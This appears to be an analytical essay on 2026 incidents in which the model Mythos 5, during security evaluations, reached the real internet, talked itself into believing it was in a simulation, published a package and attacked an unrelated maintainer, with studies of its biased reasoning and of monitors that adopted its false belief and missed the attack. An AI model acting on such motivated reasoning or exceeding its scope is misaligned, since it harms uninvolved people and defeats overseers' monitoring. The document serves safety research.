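Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881. At action 81 it noted that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", then decided it was in a simulation after all. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it gave two reasons. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' genuine security certificates, and the systems' clocks showed 2026. The second reason is especially weak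 because a model always runs after its training data ends, so it should expect an unfamiliar date in reality as well as in a simulation.

### The account that Anthropic withdrew

The July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this account, Anthropic had told the models something false, they had "arguably reasonably" believed it, and they had then followed the exercise's instructions.

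Critics objected that Anthropic had inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, which can be incomplete or misleading. They also suspected that the models had adopted whichever belief let them finish the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, was more cautious about a separate incident with Mythos 5 that it disclosed in August. AISI wasn't yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

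By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had identified two problems with the models themselves. The models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It was still unclear whether they had knowingly disregarded signs that the environment was real. In September, Anthropic conceded that Claude's own statements had been too weak a basis for the July claims about its beliefs. By then, Anthropic had measured the belief in several other ways, and Mythos 5 had the worst results.

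### A second observer without the history

For the first of these measurements, Anthropic gave each tool output from the incident to a fresh instance of Mythos 5, without anything that came before it, and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the running model had clearly labelled what it received as real in about 1% of cases, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and taken no position in 27%. (The 1% stands for three cases, which would be only 0.2% of the run's 1,881 actions, so Anthropic presumably counted a subset.)

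The fresh instance is a second observer with the same abilities as the running model, but it starts without an estimate, so nothing from earlier in the run can influence its reading. When the two disagree about the same output, the difference must come from the running model's history or from how Anthropic obtained the answers.

Some of it does come from the latter, because the fresh instances had to answer a direct question, while the running model only commented when it happened to. But even among the cases in which the running model took a position, it read less than 2% as real. Its prompt had also told it that there was no internet, which the fresh instances hadn't been told. That is a good reason to start with a strong belief in a simulation, but not to read a genuine certificate as evidence *for* one, because whether a piece of evidence counts for or against a claim doesn't depend on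 what the reader believed beforehand.

Anthropic's assessment doesn't report the fresh instance's false-alarm rate, the share of outputs from simulated systems that it would also call real. Suppose the rate is 20%. A verdict of "real" then multiplies the odds of reality by 0.79/0.20, or about 4. If the rate is 70%, the verdict multiplies the odds by only about 1.1 and provides almost no evidence. Designers of security exercises try to make them look realistic, so a high rate is possible.

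Three other results come close to a control, but none of them settles the matter:

- When Anthropic edited the transcript to add signs of a simulation, the running Mythos 5 almost never wrote that its target might be real. It can therefore recognise a fake, but these fakes were meant to be recognisable, and the model had its history.
- Fresh instances of the internal research model judged 66% of the evidence from its long investigation to be real, so they didn't call everything real. That evidence came from the real internet too, however, which makes 66% a second detection rate.
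- AISI ran eight models through 100 security challenges in which everything was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that all the models except GPT-6 Astra stated in their reasoning that internet services were real more often than that they were simulated. These were models in the middle of a task, but the result suggests that false alarms could be common when the simulation is good.

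A better control would be easy to run, because the exercises also contained simulated machines. Fresh instances could receive the outputs of those machines in the same way as the outputs from the real internet.

The missing rate matters most for using fresh instances as an alarm. It matters less for showing bias, because the running model and the fresh instances judged the same outputs. The gap between the two was smaller for the internal research model. During its investigation, it described 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, 24% as ambiguous and 38% as signs of a simulation, while fresh instances described 66% as signs of a real system. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the investigation, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion wasn't a fluke.

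### Asking the same question throughout the run

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. These are approximate shares of answers that acknowledged this:

| Point in the run | Acknowledged possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Just after it committed to publishing the package (action 70) | 88% |
| Until action 170 | 60% |
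| Action 250 | 15% |
| From then until the first compaction (action 870) | 5–25% |
| After the first compaction, including when it published the package (action 1,400) | Near 0% |
| After the second compaction (action 1,690) | 40%, settling at 30% |

The high figure at the start fits poorly with the July account because it means the model could acknowledge a risk to real systems around the time it chose its plan. Over the following hours, it encountered real email providers, payment pages and security scanners, but its answers became steadily less accurate.

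The jumps need a different explanation, because nothing outside the model changed at those moments. As in Codex, compaction replaces the long history with a summary, so the stated belief must have changed because of what the summary kept, dropped or reworded. AISI found a clear example of rewording in its own incident, where the summary called real people "personas" and used the word "sim". The model's earlier guess came back to it as part of the record, as if the tank's observer had written down its own estimate and later read it as a gauge reading.

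These answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% when Anthropic described the exchange as a private note that no operator would read. It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%), but the difference could be noise.

Mythos 5's answers became less consistent when Anthropic challenged them. When the model conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and declared the environment certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, when challenged, called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% without any new evidence. Even a 1% chance should have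 been enough to make it check, because a malicious package can harm strangers' systems, but it never tested its surroundings systematically.

### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation had allowed it to take harmful actions, weakening the belief should have reduced them. Anthropic tested this at action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. Anthropic edited the tool outputs just before each action to include signs that the system was real or fake, such as certificate details, and replayed the next five turns.

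| Evidence before action 67 | Wrote that the target might be real | Acted outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a fake system | Almost never | About 45% |
| Unedited | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | About 88% | About 45% |

The model's statements changed a great deal, but its actions hardly changed. At action 58, it acted outside the sandbox in 74% to 89% of replays, and the evidence again had no clear effect. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". In the original run, it also said five times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, though never while considering a harmful action.

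A blunter message did work. Anthropic added a line to a tool's output to tell the model that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model could therefore act on the fact when the evidence could not be read any other way, but it treated weaker evidence as compatible with carrying on.

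The model made a bad decision as well as holding a false belief. In the edited transcripts, signs that the environment was real corrected most of the error in what the model wrote but did not change its actions. Without this evidence, the belief might have seemed to be the only fault, because publishing the package might have been a legitimate solution in a simulation.

AISI's experiments suggest the same conclusion. In its incident, internet access was deliberate, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it attacked the maintainer of a software project who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt that situation in a simulator and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary, such as that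 the maintainer was not an authorised target. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary reduced this to three of 25.

Most of the other models had the same gap between answers and actions. But when AISI asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, the gap remained clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

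### Reminders that wear off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued largely because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between that message and the harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
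| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Nothing in those turns revoked the instruction, and it remained in the context. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. This is discouraging for anyone who reminds an agent of a fact at the start of a long task, since a run like this one has hundreds of turns. A program could repeat the reminder before each risky action, so that no turns come between them.

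The wording of the reminder also matters. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the agent does have access, the second wording gives it a false belief, and when it finds a working connection it may conclude that the connection is part of the simulation. The first wording is an instruction, so it applies whether or not the agent has access.

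### Signs in the activations

Anthropic also used tools that turn activations into text to look for doubts that Mythos 5 never wrote down. In 234 actions, the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of these (19%), the natural language autoencoder's description of the activations included a sign that something was real. For instance, when the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, the autoencoder's description was that a real one had loaded.

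A second tool compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. Words that express uncertainty, such as "perhaps", scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences about other things. When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions by calling its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%).

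Anthropic rightly calls these results inconclusive. The autoencoder can invent details, and "a real payment page" may only mean a page that works. "Building a justification for continuing" also describes a model that sincerely argues that its surroundings are fake, because its text does justify continuing. The 19%, like the fresh instances' 79%, is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The results for the internal research model at least include a comparison. The tool found signs of rationalising in 10 of 210 answers where the model carried on, and no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped.

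### A belief that no evidence can change

Bayes' rule shows how far the evidence should have moved the model. Write S for "this is a simulation" and R for "this is real". Each new sign e changes the odds as follows:

new odds of S to R = old odds × P(e | S) / P(e | R)

Suppose an agent starts out 95% sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 19 to 1. It then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely in reality as in a simulation. Each sign halves the odds, so after ten they are 19 to 1,024, a probability of about 2%.

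Suppose the agent assumes that the simulation can produce anything the real internet can. Whenever it sees a sign of reality, it reasons that a good simulation would show that too. It therefore treats the sign as equally likely on the real internet and in a simulation, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.

| Signs of reality seen | Each half as likely in a simulation | Simulation assumed to produce anything |
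|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | 37% | 95% |
| 10 | 2% | 95% |

The mistake is to treat what a simulation *could* show as what it probably *would* show. A simulated website might have a crude certificate, no certificate, or a perfect copy of the real one. If one simulation in ten has a perfect copy, seeing it should cut the odds of a simulation to about a tenth of what they were, even though a simulation could have produced it.

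There is a more respectable version of the argument, which is that the signs aren't independent. Somebody who had copied the whole internet would have got all ten right at once. Let ρ be the share of simulations that are perfect replicas in this sense, and let the rest show each sign half as often as reality does. The ten signs together then have a relative likelihood of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/1,024

After ten signs, the probability of a simulation is still 66% if ρ is one in ten, but about 4% if ρ is one in a thousand. The dispute is therefore about how plausible a perfect replica was in the first place. It seems very implausible that somebody would fully copy email providers, payment firms and security scanners for an exercise about one fictional company. But no observation from inside could rule out a perfect replica, just as no residual in the power grid could reveal coordinated errors.

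The starting belief also matters. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and security exercises usually are simulated. An agent that began 99.9% sure it was in a simulation would be roughly 50% sure after the same ten signs. That belief would be defensible, but it would not justify an attack that had a one-in-two chance of hitting strangers.

Bayes' rule also offers a test for biased reasoning that doesn't require knowing the truth. An agent's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after its next observation:

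P(S) = P(e) × P(S | e) + P(not e) × P(S | not e)

If finding a piece of evidence would make a simulation more likely, failing to find it must make a simulation less likely. An agent that treats both outcomes as support for a simulation is breaking this rule, whether or not it is in one. Mythos 5 came close to this in AISI's tests, where it cited agreement between GitHub and other sources about the date as a sign of a high-quality simulation. Disagreement between the sources would have been much better evidence of a simulation. A program could look for this error by making the agent write down, before running a check, what each possible result would mean.

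### Confusion or motivation

Researchers use the term *motivated reasoning* when a model's reasoning leads to whatever conclusion lets it continue. This differs from confusion, in which the model merely weighs evidence badly. Better evidence should correct a confused model, but a model engaged in motivated reasoning can find a reason to discount that evidence too.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of argument about the maintainer that they judged clearly invalid. The most common appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers. It claimed that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted as a target because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human developers who use such assistants also have these files. Another invalid argument was that the exercise had to have a solution and the model had found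 no other route, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

Every invalid argument Järviniemi and colleagues saw favoured a simulation over a real person. If the mistakes came from carelessness alone, some should have favoured a real person, just as the innovations in a healthy tank fall on both sides of zero. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

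Mythos 5's answers became more wrong as it invested more in the attack. AISI questioned it after every turn in the 25 runs with all the clarifications, and it stated more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. A judge model that saw only the tool calls and their results found that this evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, had no bearing on it in six and supported it in one. The judge is another observer without the agent's conclusions, and AISI gave it a better-defined question than the one in Anthropic's test by telling it to consider only how much likelier each result was under one hypothesis than under the other. However, the results came from a simulator, so the runs show how Mythos 5 handles evidence but can't replace the record of the real incident.

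A less sinister explanation is that the model learned a habit in training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so "this is fake" is usually the right answer there. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that a website was simulated and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. Such a habit could produce the same one-sided errors on the real internet without any drive to reach a convenient conclusion. But these excuses became rarer during training, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

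Training can reduce the problem. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and it now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more environments meant to teach good conduct averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Newer models also took severely harmful actions less often in simulated capture-the-flag tests. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the tests can't show whether they would make the same inference on the real internet.

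METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, but had published no results by early December 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, so METR's verdict isn't an independent check on Anthropic's account of the incidents.

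### Monitors that believed the agent

Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents to test whether a second model that reads an agent's reasoning would notice a false belief. One was an *offline monitor*, which reviews transcripts afterwards. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look mainly for sabotage, followed by a filter.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
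|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, because the model had written about the harm |
| Auto mode, which blocks risky actions in Claude Code | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
| Classifiers that detect hacking | Flagged over 40% of turns | Over 40% | Over 40% |

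The offline monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning and adopted the agent's false belief that nothing in its environment was real, so it classified the agent's actions as permissible. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help. In the internal research model's transcript, the monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or results, perhaps because they didn't make it obvious that anyone had been harmed. It caught that incident only because the model eventually recognised the harm and wrote about it. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught both incidents.

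The classifiers would have stopped all three attacks, but they detect hacking, not mistaken beliefs. They flagged many turns before the models had reached the public internet, when the exercise required hacking. Auto mode can miss a real attack because it is instructed to allow intended exercise activity, and the internal research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic doesn't use either in security tests because both raise too many alarms there.

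After the incidents, Anthropic built live monitors that watch for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. They block the action, end the run and alert a person, and in Anthropic's tests they reliably caught this behaviour. A program can check whether a machine is connected to the internet without relying on what the agent believes.
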